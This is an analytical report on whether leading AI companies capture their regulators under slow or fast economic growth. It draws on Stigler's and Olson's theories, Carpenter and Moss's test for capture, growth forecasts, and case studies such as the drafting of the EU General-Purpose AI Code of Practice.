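# Economic growth and the capture of AI regulators by leading companies

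## What regulatory capture means and what counts as slow or fast growth

Regulatory capture occurs when public rules, or the agency that enforces them, come to favor the industry they are supposed to restrain. The textbook examples are from the United States, where critics accused a railroad commission of working for the railroads and an aviation board let no new major airline into the market for decades. Scholars have argued since the middle of the twentieth century about how common capture is, what causes it, and whether anything short of abolishing the agency can end it. The argument now extends to artificial intelligence, where a handful of very rich companies build systems that governments have only recently begun to supervise.

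Economic growth could make capture more or less likely. The economist Mancur Olson thought that organised interests accumulate in stable societies and slow their growth, so stagnation and capture would go together. But a booming industry has more money to spend on politics, and it may also change faster than regulators can follow. It is therefore unclear whether leading AI companies would capture their regulators more easily in a slow-growing economy or in one that AI is transforming. Answering that question requires a definition of capture that rules some cases out, and numbers for "slow" and "fast" growth.

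### Stigler's market for regulation

Economists once treated regulation mostly as a way to correct market failures. George Stigler of the University of Chicago argued instead, in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and runs mainly for its benefit. He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" there, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. He described regulation as a market in which industries want things that only the state can give, such as subsidies, limits on new competitors, restrictions on substitute products and enforced minimum prices. Political parties can supply these in exchange for votes and resources such as campaign money, fund-raising help and jobs for party workers.

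Stigler's best example is the quota on oil imports, which kept American oil prices high and cost the country $5 billion or more a year. The refiners would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash, but they didn't ask for it because new firms would have entered refining to share it. The quota went to the firms already there. Their income from it is a rent, meaning income above what it takes to keep a firm in its present line of business. Rents attract new firms, which compete the rents away, so Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to try to control entry.

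The same quota shows why the public does not vote such schemes down. A $5 billion annual cost spread over the roughly 200 million Americans of the time is about $25 each. Nobody hires a lobbyist or even studies oil quotas over $25, but a refiner that collects one hundredth of the industry's benefit gains $25 million a year and will study the policy closely. Groups also face a free-rider problem, because each member enjoys a favourable law whether or not that member helped to pay for it. In a group of ten, one member's share may be worth the whole cost of the campaign, and the others notice who didn't contribute. Neither is true in a group of millions. According to ProMarket (2021), the magazine of Chicago's Stigler Center, Stigler took this point from Olson's earlier work on collective action. Wansley (2019) adds that business groups lobby repeatedly, so they build up knowledge and relationships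 and can withstand a defeat. The political scientist James Q. Wilson, quoted by Technology Liberation Front (2010), called the resulting pattern "client politics", in which a small interest gets most of the benefit and a very large number of people pay.

The companies that make the most advanced AI fit this description fairly well. There are few of them, each has a lot at stake, and the harm from a bad rule would be spread thinly across everyone who uses AI or is exposed to its risks.

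Stigler first tested his theory on state weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take freight from the railroads. Limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where railroads ran mostly long hauls (on which trucks competed less) and where the roads were better. Those three variables accounted for about half of the variation between states for four-wheel trucks, and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana protected the railroads more openly, capping the payload at 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railroad stations and so competed with trains, and at 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one and so did not. Stigler admitted that his second test, on when states began to license occupations such as barbers and dentists, gave weak results. Over half of the coefficients were not statistically significant. Together, the tests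 are reasonable evidence that industries often shape regulation, but weak evidence that they do so as a rule.

The theory also had trouble explaining cases where industry plainly did not get its way. Randall Kroszner, in Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences*, mentions the rules that made electric utilities charge a customer 500 miles from the grid the same as one next door. Sam Peltzman's later model, in which a regulator trades off producers' support against consumers', was partly meant to explain such cases. Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, criticised the older political-science version, in which agencies start out virtuous and the industry gradually conquers them. He asked why an industry strong enough to conquer an agency had not prevented its creation, and which industry is supposed to win when one agency supervises rivals, as the Interstate Commerce Commission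 did with railroads, truckers and barge lines. Posner preferred Stigler's version because it lets any well-organised group win, including customers. His question about rivals also applies to AI, because a company that sells access to a closed model and a company that gives its model away want different rules.

### A test that some cases fail

*Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) gives a broad definition of capture, as any process by which special interests affect what the state does, and a narrow one, as the process by which regulated monopolies come to manipulate the agencies meant to control them. The broad definition is too broad because it includes ordinary lobbying, such as when a company comments on a draft rule and gets one clause changed. The narrow definition leaves out legislatures and also AI companies, since none of them is a monopoly. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal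 paper that discusses both definitions in relation to large technology companies, names fast innovation, concentrated resources and the industry's superior information as conditions that make capture more likely.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, sit in between. For them, capture is the process or result by which regulation, on paper or in practice, moves consistently away from the public interest and toward the industry's, because the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. To show capture, an investigator has to do three things:

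1. Give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could prove wrong.
2. Show that policy shifted away from it, toward what the industry wanted.
3. Show that the industry meant to cause the shift, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Lobbying alone does not pass. A company can lobby for a rule that serves the public, or lobby for a bad one and lose.

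A rule that happens to suit big firms isn't enough to show capture. Suppose a state requires every developer of a large AI model to pay for outside audits at $2 million each. A company with billions in revenue can easily afford this, but a start-up may give up. The rule is then an entry barrier that the big company may welcome, but good safety rules often have this side effect. Conversable Economist (2022), summarising Peltzman, gives the examples of American drug approval, which large firms can afford more easily than small innovators, and the bank-safety rules of 2010, which drove many small banks out. The audit rule would look more like capture if records showed that officials had planned to exempt small developers, that the big company lobbied against the exemption to keep rivals out, and that the officials then dropped it without a safety reason.

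Carpenter and Moss think scholars have been far too casual about what counts as evidence of capture. One economist noticed that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to a workplace standard on cotton dust once they complied with it, and concluded that they valued it as a barrier to new competitors. That may be true, but inertia or broad public support for the standard could also explain why they stopped. Scholars also often cite an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the new railroad commission, because it would come to share the railroads' view. The letter is evidence only that one man with an interest in the matter predicted capture.

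Carpenter and Moss accept that a test this strict will miss some real cases of capture, because companies rarely write down their intentions. They consider the aviation board perhaps the closest to a full demonstration, but even it falls short on the third step. Since the most famous case does not quite pass, the test is probably more useful for showing which evidence is missing than for deciding whether capture occurred.

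The first step is difficult because people disagree about what the public interest is. In a later piece for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests inferring it from statutes that a legislature has passed and the courts have upheld. That works for AI where such a statute exists, but it helps much less with an office that ministers set up by announcement.

Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation but the public is still better off with the rules than without them. They call it strong when the public would do better to scrap the rules or start again. Capture can also produce either more regulation or less. The industries Stigler described wanted more, to keep rivals out. In what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. One tool they describe is preemption, in which federal law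 displaces state law. For example, in the 1990s and early 2000s two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not bind the banks they supervised. Carpenter and Moss suspect that corrosive capture is easier to organise, since every firm in an industry can agree on lower costs, whereas an entry barrier helps some firms and hurts others.

### The labs and their overseers

Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. As of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead, with Meta and several Chinese developers behind them. The bodies that oversee these labs have very unequal powers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), inside the Commerce Department, tests models mainly under voluntary agreements with the labs and has no general power to block a release or fine anyone. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British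 science and technology ministry, also tests models by consent. The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to its Office of Emergency Services, and its attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, provides for an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. The Federal Trade Commission has no special mandate for AI, but it can subpoena companies and act against unfair or deceptive practices in any industry.

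Capture would look different at each of these bodies. An office that can test models only with a lab's consent has few rules for the lab to distort. A lab that wanted to weaken it would seek lenient evaluations or try to keep the office from gaining binding powers. Efforts to block such powers would leave little trace. In Brussels, companies can fight over rules and fines, so both entry-barrier and corrosive capture are possible.

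### Three kinds of growth

"Growth" can mean growth of the whole economy, of the AI industry, or of what the best AI systems can do. People switch between these meanings, which matters here because different theories of capture depend on different ones. Olson wrote about whole economies. Arguments about how much cash companies can spare for lobbying concern the industry, and arguments that regulators cannot keep up concern AI capabilities.

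The three can move separately. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that the firms producing AI models have grown extremely fast and now make up a noticeable share of the software industry's output, but that AI has so far had only a small effect on the productivity of the whole economy. They attribute the recent pickup in American productivity to causes that predate generative AI.

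Forecasters also expect AI to become much more capable without economic growth speeding up much. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) surveyed economists, AI experts, forecasters with unusually accurate records, and the general public about three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the "moderate" scenario, AI can do almost any freelance software job that takes an experienced person five days. In the "rapid" scenario, it surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. The economists gave the moderate scenario a 47 percent chance and the rapid one 14 percent, so on balance they expected large advances. Yet their median forecast for American growth was 2.5 percent a year, barely above the recent average of 2.4 percent. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, which has the same title, their reasons included the decades that electrification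 took to raise productivity, an ageing population, and shortages of power and chips. The survey closed in February 2026, so the forecasts don't reflect advances in AI later that year.

### Slow and fast in numbers

As a working definition, growth is slow if AI adds at most about one percentage point a year to economic growth, and fast if AI raises growth to several times the usual 2 to 3 percent. Some serious forecasts fall in the wide gap between the two. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts the range of published forecasts at 0.1 to 30 percent of extra growth a year.

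The low end of the range comes from a 2024 estimate by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. He estimated the share of the economy's tasks that AI can profitably take on and the saving on each, then multiplied them. He got about 0.07 percentage points a year of extra total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) converts his estimates for GDP into 0.12 percent a year. Also in 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula and, by Karger and colleagues' account, got 0.5 to 1.3 points. The results differ because the inputs differ, as the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains. Since the formula multiplies several uncertain fractions, slightly more optimistic values for each can raise the forecast a lot.

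Acemoglu's figure is also based on AI roughly as it was at the time. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) accounts for improvement in the models. In its experiments, each year of progress in frontier models cut the time people needed for professional tasks by 8 percent. If that trend continued, productivity would rise by about 20 percent over a decade, or 1.8 percent a year, which is above the slow case and far below the fast one. The estimate relies on this one trend and leaves out any effect of AI on the speed of research.

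The highest forecasts depend on that omitted effect. If AI can automate research as well as production, more output funds more research, which raises output again. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has spoken of 10 to 15 percent growth a year, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner of 30 percent or more. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* cites both and notes that such predictions are common among AI insiders.

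The table puts some of these on one scale. If a forecast covers only AI's contribution, the table adds that to ordinary growth of 2 percent a year, which alone would take an economy from 100 to 122 in ten years.

| Forecast | Growth per year | Economy after ten years (start = 100) | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's 2024 estimate | 2.1% | 123 | *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* |
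| Goldman Sachs, widespread adoption | 2.7% | 130 | *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* |
| Economists, if AI progress is rapid (late 2040s) | 3.5% | 141 | Karger and colleagues |
| Steady improvement in models | 3.8% | 146 | *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* |
| AI experts, if AI progress is rapid (late 2040s) | 5.3% | 168 | Karger and colleagues |
| Amodei | 10–15% | 259–405 | OODA Loop |
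| Artificial general intelligence scenario | 18% | 523 | *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* |
| Aschenbrenner | 30% | 1,379 | OODA Loop |

Whether Goldman Sachs belongs in the slow group depends on which figure is used. Its row is based on a projected 7 percent rise in world GDP over ten years. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists the bank's 2023 work at 1.5 percentage points a year for American labour productivity, which would put it outside the slow group.

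The economists' row stands out because, even when asked to assume AI that beats people at most things by 2030, the median economist forecasts only one percentage point more growth than otherwise, right at the edge of the slow case. The economists are quite uncertain, with a range for the late 2040s of 1 to 7 percent. The AI experts in the same survey forecast higher growth, but still far less than Amodei does, so the most quoted insiders are a poor guide to what people in the field expect. Karger and colleagues find that most of the long-run disagreement among experts is about what very capable AI would do to the economy, whereas Cunningham attributed the disagreement over growth mainly to different views of how fast AI will improve. If Karger and colleagues are right, watching AI improve will not be enough to tell whether growth will be slow or fast.

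US growth is currently on the slow side. It is put at 2.6 percent for 2026, and large banks forecast 1.9 to 2.5 percent for 2027, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) in *华尔街大行预测2027年美国GDP增速降至1.9%至2.5%，AI投资越过峰值* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The banks expect the slowdown because growth in AI investment is passing its peak, and JPMorgan's economists compare the economy to a plane flying on one engine.

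That sounds like a much bigger role for AI than Furman (2026) finds in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*. Using the Federal Reserve's own model of the economy, he estimates that building data centres has raised American GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because most of the equipment is imported. Including the accompanying stock market boom brings the estimate to about 0.6 percent. These are increases in the level of GDP over the whole boom so far, so the addition per year is smaller. They also leave out any gain in productivity, where Furman sees signs that are "debatable and not large". He acknowledges that this is only one model, but AI's contribution would have to be several times his estimate before the American economy left the slow category. The model also implies that if the building stopped and the gains in AI shares vanished, GDP would lose roughly what it had gained, and would lose it faster.

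## How AI companies influence the rules that govern them

AI companies began trying to shape the rules for their industry well before most of those rules existed. The industry was booming at the time while the wider economy grew at its usual pace, so the evidence covers only one combination of growth rates. Researchers have interviewed policy experts, coded news stories and traced the sources that companies cite in submissions to federal agencies, and campaigners have followed one European rulebook through its drafts. This work mostly documents attempts to influence the rules, and there is much less evidence that those attempts changed them.

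### What experts would call capture

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, held 17 interviews in early 2024 with people working on AI policy in government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mainly in the United States. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The study defines capture much as Carpenter and Moss do, so it also needs an account of the public interest. This was already a problem in the interviews, where people named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Only preventing harm came up in most of the interviews (15 of 17).

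Most of the interviewees described a captured policy as one with rules that are too weak, or no rules at all. Their examples included an exemption for particular companies, duties that fall on businesses using a model but not on its developer, and a law that leaves the industry to regulate itself. Some worried about enforcement. One pointed to racially targeted housing advertisements on Facebook and said that technology companies had broken old rules for up to ten years because the enforcers didn't understand what was happening.

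Only three interviews dealt with companies using regulation against their competitors, which was Stigler's main concern. One expert thought AI developers had no reason to try this yet because they had not worked out how to make money. Another said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model already costs a billion dollars. The first reason is much weaker now that the leading labs have large revenues. The second still applies to anyone who wants to build a frontier model, but probably not to smaller developers. A former congressional staffer suggested that a big company could use a cheaper strategy and get its existing practices written into law, so that competitors have to match them.

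Other writers worry much more about rules that are too strict. Metcalf, in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), argues that powerful organisations could use safety rules to enrich themselves unjustly. According to the summary on Longterm Wiki, Metcalf blames the technical complexity of the field, the high stakes and the small number of large firms, and expects smaller developers to be among the victims. *Law Proofing the Future* takes a similar view of technology law in general and would leave most problems to the courts and to long-standing law on fraud, contracts and injury. Metcalf warns about what may happen but doesn't establish how often it does. Having fewer rules would help if companies capture AI regulation by making it too strict, but it would give companies what they want if they capture it by keeping it weak. Wei and colleagues also doubt the sincerity of some companies'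 complaints about capture, which seem to serve those companies' interests.

The table lists the channels of influence that came up most often in the interviews.

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Warning that regulation would lose an AI race with China; running workshops on which risks matter |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners, lobbying through trade associations |
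| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university labs; supplying the computing power they need |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of models and training data; publicising flattering uses |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Officials deferring to industry engineers or wanting to be close to famous executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles; co-hosting media events |

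*Source: Wei and colleagues*

Companies can set the agenda without changing anyone's mind about a particular rule. A company that publishes a voluntary safety policy gives lawmakers a starting point, and they may never consider a different one. Companies can also move a debate into engineering detail. The former staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics, an argument a congressional office is bound to lose. Companies can also influence academia without changing researchers' views, by finding and funding those who already agree with them.

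These counts partly reflect which channels the interviewees recognised, because the interviewer showed them a table of possible channels and asked which were most relevant. The counts do not measure how much each channel matters. The sample was small and not random, and nobody was yet enforcing rules for general-purpose AI in the United States, Britain or the EU. Most interviewees did not think that American AI policy was captured, although many were uneasy about the industry's influence. Wei and colleagues also warn against concluding that it was captured.

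### Safety research as an argument against rules

In one form of agenda-setting, a company cites its own safety work as a reason not to regulate it. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, distinguish this from avoidance, in which a company designs its technology so that an existing law no longer seems to apply. For example, privacy laws often apply only to information that identifies people. When Google and Mastercard made a deal in 2018 to match online advertisements with purchases in shops, they used encrypted data, and Google argued that neither company could see personal information about the other's customers. Avoidance may harm the public as much as a bad rule does, but it hardly counts as capture because it leaves the rule and the regulator unchanged.

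AI companies often argue against new rules on the grounds that the tests labs run on their models are still immature. In a 2023 consultation, OpenAI described the science of risk evaluation as "nascent" and suggested that governments help to develop it. Anthropic's chief executive made the same point in 2024 about SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor later vetoed, and called it a reason not to legislate too prescriptively too early. Several labs have also promised to adopt certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability. Yew and Judge see a feedback loop in which companies treat the tests as good enough to support these promises but too immature to support a law, and research on better tests then makes the promises look more credible.

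The two positions are not strictly inconsistent. A company can rewrite its own policy within weeks if a test turns out to be useless, while a legislature usually can't change a law that quickly. Yew and Judge also do not claim that the tests are worthless. But the argument may always apply, because as long as AI capabilities grow quickly, each generation of models needs new tests and the science remains immature. Faster growth in capabilities therefore strengthens the argument, regardless of what happens in the wider economy.

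Yew and Judge also describe a case in which a company got what it asked for. In 2021 Google asked the EU to make clear that the AI Act did not cover open-source software. The final Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk or fall under the Act's bans or its special transparency duties. In the same submission, Google also wanted the EU to prioritise privacy technologies that would make it difficult to show regulators a system's training data. The final Act does not explicitly exempt these technologies, although it lets companies protect trade secrets when they summarise their data. Google's success with open source is therefore weak evidence of its power. Universities and small developers also gain from that exemption, and lawmakers may have had them in mind.

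### Counting influence in the news

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, tried to map the whole range of tactics. From earlier research and months of weekly discussions they built a list of 27 "mechanisms of capture" in five categories:

- direct influence on policy, such as lobbying and private meetings
- conflicting involvement, such as officials who own shares in a company they oversee
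- market influence, such as writing technical standards in an industry consortium
- elusion of law, such as ignoring a statute or reading it in a self-serving way
- influence on knowledge and public debate, such as funding research or playing down risks

The team then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. The first 25 came from a collection that researchers had shared with one another because the articles were about capture. The other 75 were Reuters stories from the months around three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU AI Act. Two members of the team read each article separately, recorded every mechanism they saw and copied out the passage that supported it. They then discussed their differences and dropped any label they couldn't agree on. For instance, one reader labelled a partnership between the French developer Mistral and a German defence start-up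 as economic coercion of the German government, but the team removed the label after deciding that coercion required an explicit threat.

The final count was 249 instances. The most common categories were influence on knowledge and debate, and elusion of law, which mostly meant breaches or disputed readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. Nearly half of the articles also contained an argument justifying the companies' position, most often that regulation stifles innovation, followed by complaints about red tape and appeals to the national interest.

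Before the discussions, the two readers had marked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 articles. In another 44 they had at least one in common, and in 35 they had none. Some disagreement is normal with 27 labels, but this much suggests that another team could easily arrive at a different total. The results also depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles that researchers had collected but in only 3 percent of the Reuters stories. Companies surely did not lobby less in the months that Reuters was covering. News outlets are more likely to report a copyright lawsuit than a quiet meeting with an official, which may be why elusion of law ranks so high.

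Birhane and colleagues state that they do not try to measure how much capture occurs, and that their results do not show whether the mechanisms affect regulation. They go further in their conclusion, where they refer to "the breadth and depth of regulatory capture" and urge policymakers to treat the industry's power as an emergency. The data show how many kinds of pressure journalists have reported, but several of the 27 mechanisms, such as hyping a technology or complaining of unfair treatment, can occur without affecting any rule.

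### What companies send to federal agencies

Public comments show more directly what companies tell regulators. When an American agency proposes a rule or asks for information, anyone can submit a written comment. One theory of "information capture" holds that well-resourced companies use these comments to overwhelm an agency with technical material that only they can interpret. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined whether this happens with AI. They gathered 13,698 comments on 40 proposals and requests from ten federal agencies and kept 2,664 after removing short, duplicate and mass-campaign submissions. They then used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited.

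Businesses cited fewer sources than almost everyone else. In comments of equal length, universities, civil-society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as individual companies did, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles. Trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited legal sources about three times as often as the companies did, so the two may be dividing the work. Companies didn't cite their own work unusually often. Of all self-citations, 55 percent came from 38 organisations, which included universities and civil-society groups as well as businesses.

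This is decent evidence against one version of information capture. It is weaker evidence against the others, because a citation count does not measure what a company knows but keeps private, which is the advantage that worried the experts in 2024. A company may also cite little in public because it has better ways to reach officials. Tran and colleagues could not test whether the comments had any effect, since many of the proposals have not yet led to a regulation.

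Tran and colleagues review research from other fields, where researchers have been able to compare comments with final rules. Susan Webb Yackee and others found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, had more influence than other commenters. Alexander Love studied 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that in about two thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, the binding text did not change. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments partly to protect themselves in court. A regulator's reply to a company therefore doesn't show that the company influenced the rule.

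### The EU Code of Practice, from draft to final text

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a better case because critics could follow it through successive drafts. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that lawmakers added general-purpose models to the AI Act late in the negotiations and left their developers' duties vague. The Code spells out those duties. It is voluntary, but the Commission told developers that following it would mean less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to Mishcon de Reya's *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025).

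Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the EU AI Code of Practice from September 2024, and about 1,000 participants from companies, civil society and universities contributed through four working groups. But in April 2025 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reported that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI had been given privileged access, according to CADE Project's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*. The two groups also complained to the European Ombudswoman about conflicts of interest in June 2025, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) complained in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission was giving a few leading American companies special access just as drafting was ending.

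These critics are advocates, and there is a legitimate reason to consult the large developers most, since the Code applies to few companies and they know best how to test their own models. Wei and colleagues consider some industry participation unavoidable and useful for this reason.

Meta called the second draft of the Code of Practice "regulatory overreach" and a serious threat to AI innovation in the EU, in a confidential paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper from the same period in the German parliament's lobby register, describes the rules as overly prescriptive and possibly dangerous, and warns that they would make it harder for Europe to innovate and grow. The American government's mission to the EU also sent the Commission a letter against the Code, as Kroet (2025) reports in *Big Tech watered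 down AI Code of Practice*.

The final version of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice came out on 10 July 2025, after three drafts and a missed deadline in May. Birhane and colleagues, citing an article by Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, say that the Code became weaker at each stage until its protections for human rights were optional. A developer can therefore sign and comply with the Code without adopting those protections.

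The official description of the final text suggests a legal reason for such changes. According to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, the Code is meant to help developers meet their existing duties without adding to them. If so, any draft that required more than the Act did had to be cut back. The companies made a similar complaint about overreach, so the text could have changed because they lobbied or because their legal objection was valid.

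The companies did not get everything they wanted. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* reports that they pressed the Commission to delay enforcement of the Act and that it refused at that stage. The Code still contains a copyright chapter that requires developers to respect website owners' refusals when collecting data from the web. The Code also requires developers to say who inside the company oversees, owns, monitors and checks the most serious risks, and to give those people enough staff, money and computing power. Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed the Code, but Meta refused, which is some evidence that Meta had not captured the drafting.

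The refusal does reveal a weakness in the design, though. A voluntary code is of little use if the main developers don't join, so the drafters had good reason to write one that the companies would accept. A company could gain from this without special access or lobbying, because everyone knew it could refuse to join.

The final text also left some questions open, so companies that lost an argument over the wording can raise it again when officials decide what the wording requires. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that the Code gives developers considerable discretion over how to comply. Parts of the commitment on internal responsibilities needed clarification, and more than a year after the Code was published, the Commission's digital department published a legal analysis of that commitment, DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). The AI Office sent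 developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### How far the evidence meets the test

The table applies the three steps of Carpenter and Moss's test to the studies and to the two European cases.

| Evidence | Public interest | Shift in policy | Industry as cause |
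|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 14 goals, in conflict | Most experts saw no capture | Channels, but no measured effects |
| Birhane and colleagues | Safety, rights, rule of law | No measurement | No measurement |
| Tran and colleagues | No standard | No outcome to compare | No measurement |
| Open-source exemption | Aims of the AI Act | Exemption in the final Act | Google's request on record |
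| EU Code of Practice | Aims of the AI Act | Rights protections became optional | Objections on record |

The Code comes closest. The AI Act's stated aims give an account of the public interest that a legislature has approved, including a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. But the Act also aims to promote the use of trustworthy AI, and a company can argue that lighter rules serve that aim.

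The second step is only partly met. Compared with the earlier drafts, making rights protections optional favors the industry, but drafters sometimes ask for more than they expect to get. The final version still gives the public more than having no code would, so this would be weak capture at most.

On the third step, Meta's paper is good evidence of intention, but there is no proof that the objections had an effect. Legal limits, American diplomatic pressure and the need for signatures could each have produced the same text.

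Counting meetings can't show how much companies influenced the rules. One expert told Wei and colleagues that 77 percent of the registered meetings on AI that senior Commission members held in 2023 were with the industry. But the AI Act might have been the same if the figure had been 50 percent. An official might drop a clause after a meeting because the company has shown that the required test doesn't exist, or because the company has threatened to keep its product out of Europe. The register would show one meeting in both cases. Companies also lobby hardest against the rules that would cost them most, so a strict law can attract more meetings than a weak one, and a high count could even be a sign that the industry is losing.

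Comparing clauses across drafts would be more useful. Suppose the second draft of a code has 100 clauses and companies object to 40 of them. If the next draft weakens 20 of those 40 but only 6 of the other 60, then probably either the objections mattered or the companies picked the clauses that were easiest to attack. Officials' notes on why they made each change could help separate these explanations. A researcher could also check what happened to clauses that only civil-society groups opposed. If drafters accepted good legal arguments from companies and ignored equally good ones from everyone else, that would be much stronger evidence of capture than frequent meetings.

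## How interest groups accumulate and block new technology

In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), Mancur Olson tried to explain why Britain grew slowly after the Second World War while Germany and Japan, which had lost the war, grew fast. He blamed Britain's slow growth on the interest groups that build up in any country that stays stable for long enough. Part of his argument was that such groups block new technology. Other economists have since made formal models of that part and compared them with the history of craft guilds in Italy and England.

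### Why stable societies collect interest groups

Olson started from his earlier point that small groups overcome the free-rider problem more easily than large ones, so they form first. Large groups have to offer members something extra, such as cheap insurance, or threaten people who don't join (Heckelman, 2007, *Explaining the Rain*). Even small groups need time to organise, so a state has more lobbies as it gets older.

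Most interest groups have more to gain from redistribution than from growth. Suppose the members of an association earn 1 percent of the nation's income. If they campaign for a policy that makes the country $100 million richer, they pay for the whole campaign and get about $1 million of the benefit. A tariff that transfers $10 million to them may cost the country $100 million in lost output, but their share of that loss is only about $1 million. A group that included most of society would be more reluctant to seek the tariff because it would bear most of the loss, but such groups are the hardest to form.

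Olson called an interest-group coalition that seeks a larger share of income for its members a "distributional coalition". Coalitions decide slowly because their members have to bargain with one another before they can act, as Marginal Revolution's *The Rise and Decline and Rise Again of Mancur Olson* explains. They usually agree on prices rather than quantities, because members can check a competitor's price more easily than its output. When a new machine changes everyone's costs, members who do well under the old arrangement have no reason to hurry. Olson expected countries with many coalitions to develop what he called institutional sclerosis, in which they adopt technology late, move workers and capital to new uses slowly, and end up with complicated regulation.

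War, revolution or foreign occupation can destroy interest groups, or the channels through which they influence policy. Growth should then be fastest in a country that has recently had an upheaval and where people expect stability. Heckelman notes that constant upheaval doesn't help, because it creates new opportunities to seek rents.

In Olson's theory, long periods of stability lead to slow growth. He did not argue that slow growth makes capture more likely. If AI raised American growth to 10 percent next year, the medical associations, unions and trade associations that have formed since the Civil War would still exist. Olson's theory alone therefore gives little reason to expect less capture in a fast-growing AI economy, at least at first. To predict less capture, it would have to be combined with an account of how fast growth weakens existing groups.

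### Testing Olson on growth rates

Olson tested his theory on the American states. He measured each state's age from its admission to the Union, but dated the former Confederate states from the end of the Civil War because he considered their institutions new after it. Older states had more union members and slower income growth, and states with more union members also grew more slowly. But his young states include most of the South, which was poor, and poor regions often grow faster than rich ones simply because they have more catching up to do.

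Heckelman reviewed more than 50 later works and concluded that the theory is "generally but certainly not universally supported". Statistical studies and histories of single countries supported it about equally. Heckelman co-wrote several of the supportive studies, but his review found no sign that results depended on the method, the type of publication or where the researchers worked. A bigger problem is that few studies tested whether groups accumulate over time. Most looked for a link between stability and growth and assumed that interest groups explained it.

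Wilson, Coates and Heckelman (2007), in *Special-Interest Groups and Growth*, counted the groups directly. Using 169 observations from 86 countries at two points in time, they found that countries with more groups had slower growth in their economies, capital stock and productivity. In an earlier study of 42 countries, *Interest Groups and Investment*, Coates and Heckelman (2003) found that groups reduced investment in the rich countries of the OECD but had a different effect elsewhere. Groups may also have some benefit, since Heckelman and Wilson (2014), in *Interest Groups and the "Rise and Decline" of Growth*, found that growth was steadier in countries with more of them.

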